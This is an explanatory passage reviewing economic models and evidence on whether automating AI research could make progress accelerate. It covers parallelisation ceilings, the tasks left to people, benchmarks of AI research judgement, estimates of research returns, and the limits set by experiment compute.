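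Trammell argues in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026) that this is implausible. In his example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over. Chan and colleagues also warn that equations like Jones's may fail for extremely large amounts of labour, because economists have checked them only against growth of a few per cent a year.

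Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research labour a project can use at once. The ceiling depends on "parallelisation technology", his term for tools that divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents. If a laboratory's tools can coordinate 100,000 AI researchers, going from 10,000 to 100,000 speeds up its work, but adding more has no effect until the tools improve.

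Part of the ceiling comes from experiments, because training a model involves a long series of calculations, many of which need the result of the one before. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but they can't shorten each one the way faster chips can. The rest comes from coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they have different plans, learn from one another's results and can fit their work together.

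The ceiling can rise, and Trammell considers three cases. All of them assume that AI does the research and that the loop would keep accelerating without a ceiling.

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the amount of labour, it makes no difference.
- If it rises more slowly than labour but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

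Past data on how much researchers achieved cannot settle whether AI research will keep speeding up, because they come from a period when, in Trammell's view, laboratories were usually short of researchers rather than of ways to coordinate them. He also expects a large one-off rise in the ceiling set by coordination when AI replaces people, since AI researchers can share information so easily.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supposes that 90 per cent of scientific work is routine and the other 10 per cent is a chain of new ideas. If AI did the routine work ten times as fast, science as a whole would go about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the routine work took no time, science would go only 10 times as fast. Adding more agents can't shorten the chain, because each idea depends on the one before it.

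But better or faster agents might raise the limit. If an AI needed half as long to find each new idea, the limit would rise from 10 times to 20. A researcher with better judgement could also skip some of the failed attempts between good ideas. Trammell says that AI could speed up research by becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous. His ceiling is a strong objection to forecasts that depend mainly on the number of AI researchers, but a weaker one to forecasts that depend on their speed and quality.

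Laboratories could measure how much the ceiling matters. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time, to see when the extra agents start to duplicate work. He also suggests studying past improvements to the training of one such model, in a passage of his paper that the LessWrong post *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* quotes. If the improvements work independently, a large enough team could have found them all at once, but if they work only in combination, researchers probably had to find them in order.

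The post predicts that AI systems with better memories and the ability to exchange internal states directly would largely solve the coordination problem. How long experiments take would then matter more.

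## The research tasks that stay human

When AI does most of a job, the part people still do can limit how fast the job gets done. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work, and AI learns to do a share s of it instantly. People then have 100 × (1 − s) hours of work left, so the project goes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Hours left for people | Greatest speed-up |
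|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

The share of research that AI automates has to be measured in working time. AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes, but if coding takes up 30 per cent of researchers' time, an AI that could instantly write all their code would make research only 1.4 times as fast.

The limit assumes fixed proportions, meaning that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before and extra code can't make up for a shortage of good ideas. It also assumes that the laboratory doesn't reorganise its work to suit AI, and that people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well. If the programmers are bad at choosing experiments, the speed-up will be smaller.

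### When tasks can partly replace one another

Applying the elasticity of substitution, σ, to tasks instead of inputs relaxes the assumption of fixed proportions. When σ is 0, proportions are fixed. When it is between 0 and 1, extra work on some tasks helps a little, but every task is still essential. When it is 1 or more, enough AI work on some tasks can make up for any shortage of human work on the others, so the limit disappears.

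The task model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* limits the gain from automation when σ is below 1. If AI can do a share s of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, research capacity rises by at most a factor of (1/(1 − s)) to the power 1/(1 − σ). When σ is 0, this reduces to the simple limit, 1/(1 − s).

| Share AI can do | Limit with σ = 0 | Limit with σ = 0.3 | Limit with σ = 0.61 |
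|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 10 times | 62 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 72 times | about 2,200 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | about 134,000 times |

The higher limits are also much harder to reach. With σ at 0.61 and AI able to do 80 per cent of the tasks, a laboratory with ten times as much AI labour as human labour reaches about 10 times its original capacity, far below the limit of 62 times. Even with a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour, it reaches only about 52 times its original capacity.

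The paper uses a value of 0.61 for AI research, while Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for the economy as a whole. They start from studies of how easily machines can replace workers, most of which put that elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates are an upper limit on σ between tasks because they include the flexibility firms gain by changing which tasks they automate. It is unclear how well either value fits a laboratory where AI does most of the work.

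### The Baumol effect and weak links

If σ is below 1, further progress on the tasks AI already does well soon makes little difference. Suppose a project needs 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of judgement. AI that codes ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 28. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 20.8 hours, nearly all of it judgement, so a third such improvement would save less than an hour.

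This is an example of the Baumol effect. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slower productivity growth take up a larger share. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018), which gives the farming example, combines this effect with a model in which machines take over more and more of the tasks that production requires. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. The model allows explosive growth in some cases, for example if AI takes over all the tasks involved in producing both goods and ideas.

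In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as those available in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. One reason is that people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test.

If σ is below 1, computers' share of income should fall as computing power grows. Jones and Tonetti report such a fall in US private business, from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, while computing power grew enormously.

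Jones also calculated what would happen if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he took to be half of the economy's inputs. GDP would rise by only 19 per cent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), whereas the simple limit would allow it to double. The results probably differ because the simple limit assumes people can move to the remaining work, while Jones's calculation seems to keep the other inputs fixed.

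Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links. These results are preliminary and cover an economy full of physical work. AI research happens mostly on computers, so AI could take over its weak links much sooner.

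### Most of the speed-up comes at the end

Automating one more percentage point of the work makes little difference at first but a large one near the end. Reducing the human share from 50 per cent to 49 raises the simple limit from 2 times to 2.04, while reducing it from 2 per cent to 1 raises the limit from 50 times to 100.

The shape of a take-off therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the last few tasks. The table uses the simple limit to compare two invented cases, one in which the human share falls by ten percentage points a year and one in which it halves every year.

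| Year | Human share, falling by 10 points | Limit | Human share, halving | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 times | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 25% | 4 times |
| 2 | 30% | 3.3 times | 12.5% | 8 times |
| 3 | 20% | 5 times | 6.3% | 16 times |
| 4 | 10% | 10 times | 3.1% | 32 times |
| 5 | 0% | none | 1.6% | 64 times |

In the first case, the limit rises slowly for four years and then disappears in the fifth. Research could suddenly become much faster, even though automation advanced at the same rate every year. In the second case, the limit doubles every year and there is no jump at the end.

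The human share could also stop falling at, say, 5 per cent, which would cap the speed-up at 20 times. But at 20 times the old pace, a laboratory would do a year's research in about 18 days if nothing else slowed it down. So the remaining human tasks could limit how much research speeds up and still allow a fast take-off.

Progress can also keep accelerating without the human share ever reaching zero. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share only approaches zero, and one of the two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration is that it shrinks fast enough.

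### Cotra's milestones

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, suggested three markers for this last stretch of automation in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, which she published on Planned Obsolescence in April 2026:

- **Adequacy** is the first time AI could make any progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity** is the first time that losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people.
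- **Supremacy** is the first time that removing the people would speed progress up.

Cotra points out that farming has not even reached adequacy. Although farms might lose well over 90 per cent of their output without machines, they would produce nothing without people.

An example shows how the milestones relate to the simple limit. Suppose a project would take people 100 hours without AI. AI instantly does 95 hours' worth of the work, and people do the other 5 hours, which are all judgement, so together they finish in 5 hours. How long AI would take without people depends on how good it is at the judgement.

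| How AI does on the last 5 hours of work | Time without people | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| It can't do it at all | It never finishes | None |
| It takes 30 times as long as people | 150 hours | Adequacy |
| It takes 10 times as long as people | 50 hours | Parity |
| It takes less time than people | Under 5 hours | Supremacy |

AI can therefore reach parity while it is still far worse than people at the last few tasks. It can also do 99 per cent of the work without reaching adequacy if it can't do the last 1 per cent at all.

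Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy by April 2026. If AI agents had to carry on without people, she expected them to get stuck within weeks, though she would not have been totally shocked if they could keep going. She roughly guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The last gap is the shortest because AI at parity would in effect add millions of researchers, greatly speeding up progress.

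### Evidence on research judgement

AI can now often do very large software projects if the results are easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The last human tasks may therefore be decisions that are hard to check. Researchers call skill at these decisions "research taste", which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of taste as one reason human labour could become a bottleneck.

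*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI designs experiments and learns from them once someone has chosen the problem. Its eight AI research tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results. Every model was paired with the same coding agent, so that the test would measure judgement instead of coding skill. Each attempt could use a single H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

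Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same limits and coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt on each was the standard for comparison. If that expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, including the chip, while an attempt by an expert cost about $9,123. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But their final scores, regardless of how much computation they used, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

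The tasks were easier to judge than much real research because the models got quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores, and with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

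The models didn't come up with fundamentally new ideas either. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a major component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required one. The best experts were better than the models at telling real improvements from luck. They measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

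In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to choosing what to work on. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of these proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

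AI models then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60 per cent correct, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would get 77 per cent. Because there were so few pairs, the models' scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

People often disagree about research proposals too. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and the filtering. The 77 per cent figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases.

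Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent.

### Why the two tests give different results

In TasteVal, a model can test an idea and change course, so a bad first idea only wastes some computation. TASTE requires the model to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it.

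The tests also define success differently. TASTE scores models against the experts' preferences, so a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. It could beat the experts on TasteVal, which uses measured results. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the low scores, because the models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points when the order of two proposals was swapped, which shouldn't affect a model with good judgement.

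*IdeaTaste* (2026) also tested AI without giving it feedback from experiments. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with human papers from 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals as less likely to succeed. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas did not appear in any human paper, so these were probably not good ideas that people had missed.

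AI therefore seems better at learning from results than at choosing what to try without them. If that continues, the last human tasks could be choices whose results take months to arrive or are hard to measure. These choices may take little time. If choosing problems takes 2 per cent of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, research could still be up to 50 times as fast.

### Redesigning research around AI

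The main objection to the simple limit is that laboratories will reorganise their work around what AI does well. In the project with 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of judgement, instant coding makes the work 5 times as fast. Suppose people spend those 20 hours choosing one of ten approaches. The laboratory could instead have AI try all ten and ask people to spend 4 hours comparing the results. The project would then be 25 times as fast as the original, although it would need about ten times as many experiments.

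Jones and Tonetti describe changes like this as "new procedures" for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and later with a satellite-guided tractor. Similarly, a laboratory always needs to find a good approach, but a person doesn't have to pick it in advance.

Automated research works best when AI can measure success. TasteVal suggests that AI can already do very well on such problems. But someone still has to choose what to measure, and a bad measure can reward changes that don't make AI more useful.

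Reorganising can also take a long time. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, the benefits of earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, appearing only once businesses had changed how they worked. AI laboratories can probably adapt faster than factories could, because much of the change is to software. Redwood Research expects fairly simple improvements to the software around AI models to make them significantly more useful. Research could therefore speed up sharply when a laboratory finds a better way to organise its AI, even if the model has not changed.

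## When better AI researchers outrun diminishing returns

Suppose AI takes over the last human tasks in AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Research labour can then grow only if better methods let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Progress speeds up if this growth more than offsets diminishing returns, and slows down if it falls short.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model. A laboratory has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. How long the next doubling takes depends on how many papers it needs.

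| Each doubling needs... | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many papers as the last | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 times as many | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1.5 times as many | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

In every row, improvements get harder to find. When each doubling needs three times as many papers, difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress fizzles out. When it needs only 1.5 times as many, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months.

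### The condition for acceleration

Jones's equation gives the general rule. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency, A, rises at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Dividing by A gives its growth rate:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays at the same rate if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1.

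The ratio r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by about 2.3, so the same chips can run about 2.3 times as many AI researchers, a larger increase than the doubling in effort. If r is 0.8, the workforce becomes only about 1.7 times as large, so progress slows.

The table works through three cases, all with λ at 0.6. Times are in multiples of the first doubling time.

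| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | The same | 11% longer |
| Time for 10 doublings | 7.5 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Time for 20 doublings | 11.2 | 20 | 64 |
| Time for unlimited doublings | 15 | No limit | No limit |

In the long run, efficiency reaches infinity on paper if r is above 1, and grows ever more slowly if r is below 1. But the first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take only 2.2 times as long with r at 0.8 as with r at 1.2. If the first doubling takes a month in both cases, the laboratory gets its thousandfold gain in about 17 months with r at 0.8 and 7.5 months with r at 1.2. Over that period, the starting pace could easily matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

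A fizzle can therefore still be fast. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and efficiency first doubles in one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises 32-fold in about 300 days. The same rise would take more than three years at the threefold annual gain that Genewein and colleagues estimated.

Progress can also accelerate slowly when r is above 1. When r is 1.2, progress is only twice as fast after the thousandfold gain in efficiency, and becomes ten times as fast only after a ten-billion-fold gain. Physical limits might well prevent efficiency from rising that far.

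How strongly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which cannot be worked out from r alone. If λ were 1.2 and β were 1, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 13 per cent less time than the last, instead of 7 per cent less.

The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see little reason to expect this limit to be only slightly above the level of the first AI that can automate research. They add that the sooner such AI arrives, the more room for improvement there will probably be.

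Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. People might still keep progress near that point by restricting it when it seems too fast and lifting the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments did with COVID rules.

Papers write the threshold in different ways. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use φ for 1 − β, which makes the same condition φ + λ > 1. Cunningham and colleagues compare the whole exponent on A with 1. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, that exponent is 1.1 and r is 1.2, although both describe the same loop. Anyone comparing papers needs to check whether a figure is the ratio or the exponent, whatever letter stands for it.

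### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research if they assume that AI labour will affect progress as human labour has. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, research inputs must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, with both measured in doublings.

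Suppose efficiency triples each year while research labour grows 2.3-fold. Efficiency then doubles about 1.58 times a year and labour 1.2 times, so r, the ratio of the two, is about 1.3. Neither growth rate is well known.

Computer chess has some of the best data, because the ratings of chess programs record progress year by year. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that r for chess was 0.83, which would mean a fizzle. The standard error was 0.15, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.53 to 1.12 and only just includes values that would mean an explosion. Progress in a field as narrow as chess programs may also be a poor guide to progress in general AI.

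Eth and Davidson used the same research group's estimates for four fields besides chess: 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan within a set of limits), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the amount of data that AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They also made a much rougher estimate of 4 for algorithms in general by comparing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

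They then adjusted for what these estimates leave out. Developers also improve models after the main training, which might double r, and new abilities might double it again. This gave a best guess for r of about 1 to 4. They cut that range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments. These adjustments rest mostly on judgement and are large enough to move most of the estimates across the threshold.

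The main estimate for language models comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which used the number of published papers on language processing and deep learning as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimate was 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The same method gave 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. A third estimate, for AI that learns by trial and error, had the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

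Such counts leave out work in neighbouring fields, such as the computer-vision research that inspired parts of today's language models. The efficiency data are also weak. There is only one average growth rate for each field, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was steady.

They also measured research inputs directly, using OpenAI's staff and spending on computing from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.7-fold, and they gave computing two-thirds of the weight. With efficiency tripling each year, r comes to about 0.96. So two reasonable ways of counting inputs for language models give values of r that differ by a factor of two and fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

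Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1 in a similar way, by assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. But the estimates they cite for the yearly efficiency gain range from 1.5-fold, for training small models, to 10-fold, for all improvements to methods. If inputs still tripled, r would be about 0.4 with the lowest estimate and 2.1 with the highest.

This is consistent with their finding that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. An r of 1 describes what would happen if AI did all the research, and AI now does only part of it.

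| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, counting papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, using OpenAI's staff and computing | About 0.96 | None |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Judgement, based on several fields | None | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with chips fixed |
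| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth rates at leading laboratories | About 1 | None |

Davidson and Thomas Houlden published another estimate for computer vision in 2025, of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Most of the central estimates are around or above 1, but several use the same data or the same method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Other errors could push r either way. Chan and colleagues note that efficiency and computing power grew together in the past, so these estimates may credit research with some progress that came from bigger computers. That would make r too high. But the estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after training, and they may undervalue AI that becomes smarter rather than cheaper, which would make r too low.

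The largest correction concerns experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one common assumption about how labour and computing power combine, holding experiment compute fixed would cut r to a third of its value, which would put all their estimates of r below 1.

### Ten times the pace in about 17 months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates to project how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The calculation then goes as follows:

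1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long.
2. Making progress ten times as fast takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
3. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months through better software alone. If the first doubling takes that long, nine doublings take about 17 months.

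At ten times the pace, a year of progress would take about five weeks. That would clearly meet the definition of a fast take-off used here.

The projection assumes that AI does all the research from the start, that r stays constant, and that nothing else becomes a bottleneck. It also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles useful research labour, which is questionable if the gain produces better AI researchers instead of more of them.

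The projection is probably too slow because it assumes that progress starts at today's pace. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI researchers would presumably speed up the first doubling. If that doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the whole acceleration would take about four months.

The high value of λ works in the other direction. A λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the data can still give a reasonable estimate of r, even though λ and β cannot be estimated reliably on their own.

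A projection of speed, however, depends heavily on the separate values. If r stays at about 1.4 but λ is 0.5, reaching ten times the pace takes about 44 months, compared with 17 in the original projection, and requires efficiency to rise about 15-million-fold rather than about 370-fold. A 370-fold gain on existing chips seems quite possible, but a 15-million-fold gain is much harder to believe. Even a perfect estimate of r would therefore leave it unclear whether progress could become ten times as fast.

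### Tadepalli's two conditions

The simple condition assumes that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one, which Chan and colleagues doubt. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency, so in the model quantity can still make up for quality within a task, but not across research as a whole.

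Both kinds of improvement depend on the general level of AI technology, A. When A rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. With the number of people and chips fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if two ratios are both above 1:

- **Efficiency returns:** λη/β
- **Capability returns:** λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. The efficiency returns, which are much the same as r, are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The capability returns are the number of times the upper limit that the remaining human tasks place on research doubles for the same increase in effort. Whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on the smaller of the two returns.

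If only efficiency improves quickly, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. If AI researchers instead learn to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the amount of labour limits progress. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers. They can take over more and more work from people, but there are still only 10,000 of them, so the laboratory never has more labour than they and its human staff can supply. Progress therefore slows as improvements get harder to find.

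Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in the number of researchers, as in the estimates of r. Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to the falling price of running freely available models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, this implies a gain of about 3.2-fold a year. The other half comes from three estimates of training efficiency, which bring the combined figure to about 2.5-fold a year. The number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold, so efficiency returns are 1.07.

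Estimating capability is harder because no one has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli's model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

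To work out how much research consists of long tasks, Tadepalli used 96 tasks that METR had timed people on, and estimated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. About 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons comes from better methods and the rest from more training compute, which would not grow in this scenario. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45.

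So doubling cumulative research effort would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raise the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold. The returns to capability are well above what acceleration requires, but the returns to efficiency are only slightly above it. Lowering efficiency returns by just over 6 per cent would stop the acceleration in this model.

### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

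To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew values for the model's inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 per cent probability of an explosion. The inputs came from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, when computing power was growing and people did most of the research, so even someone who fully accepted the model could not get a precise probability from them.

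The result is sensitive to what counts as a research input. The baseline includes only staff. If it also included experiment compute, research inputs would have grown about 3.2-fold a year, and efficiency returns would be 0.8 instead of 1.07.

The four estimates of efficiency growth vary even more. The estimate based on running costs would, on its own, imply efficiency returns of about 1.4. The lowest estimate, which leaves out improvements whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer, would imply returns of about 0.1.

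Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the simulated loop accelerates. Knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Sustained acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulation runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could therefore help settle the question by publishing how much less computation their models need each year to do the same work.

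The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because it depends only on which of the two returns is lower. Efficiency returns were lower in 80 per cent of draws.

Even so, the capability estimate relies on little evidence about long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects can last for months. Fitting to all tasks over one hour, instead of only those over four, would cut the estimated capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. If research tasks also could not replace one another at all, the returns would fall below 1.

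The 49 per cent also includes any sustained acceleration, however gentle. With returns of 1.07, doubling cumulative research effort would eventually make progress only about 5 per cent faster. Tadepalli calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion because efficiency would become infinite on a definite date if nothing intervened. But unless the starting pace was already very high, years of progress would not happen within months until long after the threshold was crossed.

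The model leaves out some things that could make an explosion more likely. People always keep some tasks in it, so it doesn't cover what would happen if AI did everything. If AI became far better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as higher efficiency on that task, but much better choices might also reduce the amount of other work needed.

The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so its AI researchers never have to wait for chips to test an idea. Including this constraint could make an explosion less likely.

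## Limits from experiments and from the time each round takes

A laboratory that had automated all its research labour with AI would still have to test its ideas. Tests use chips and take time. Either constraint could slow progress, but the simplest calculations of r leave out both.

### More researchers, the same chips

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the condition r > 1 assumes that thinking alone improves algorithms. Experiments probably matter a great deal too, and better software might not greatly reduce the resources they need. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because faster computers let researchers try more complex ideas. If so, software progress could slow when the stock of chips stops growing. Even the chess estimate of 0.83 partly reflects experiments, because it measured research effort by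 the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes.

In a later post, Epoch AI based the argument on a formula that economists use to combine two inputs. Tom Davidson quotes that post and replies to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Applied to AI research, the formula is:

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

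- F is research effort, which replaces L in Jones's equation.
- K is experiment compute.
- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between labour and compute.

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used one of 0.7 from a 2014 study of US manufacturing. This makes ρ about −0.4, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.71. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weights and both start at 1. If AI then raises labour to 100 while compute stays fixed, the calculation goes as follows:

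1. Labour's term is 100^(−0.4), or about 0.158. Compute's term is still 1.
2. The average of the two is 0.579.
3. Raising 0.579 to the power 1/ρ, which is −2.5, gives 3.9. A hundred times as much labour therefore produces only 3.9 times the research effort.
4. With unlimited labour, labour's term falls to 0 and the average to 0.5, so research effort reaches at most 5.7 times its original level.

The result depends heavily on σ, especially when labour grows a lot.

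| Rise in labour | Effort if σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.91 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.0 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.9 times | 6.0 times | 7.7 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 times | 10 times | 18 times | 32 times |
| 1 million times | 5.6 times | 24 times | 109 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 5.7 times | 32 times | 1,024 times | No limit |

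Davidson treats these figures as the pace of progress, but in Jones's equation the pace also depends on the parallelisation penalty, λ. If λ is 0.5 and σ is 0.71, unlimited labour would make progress only about 2.4 times as fast.

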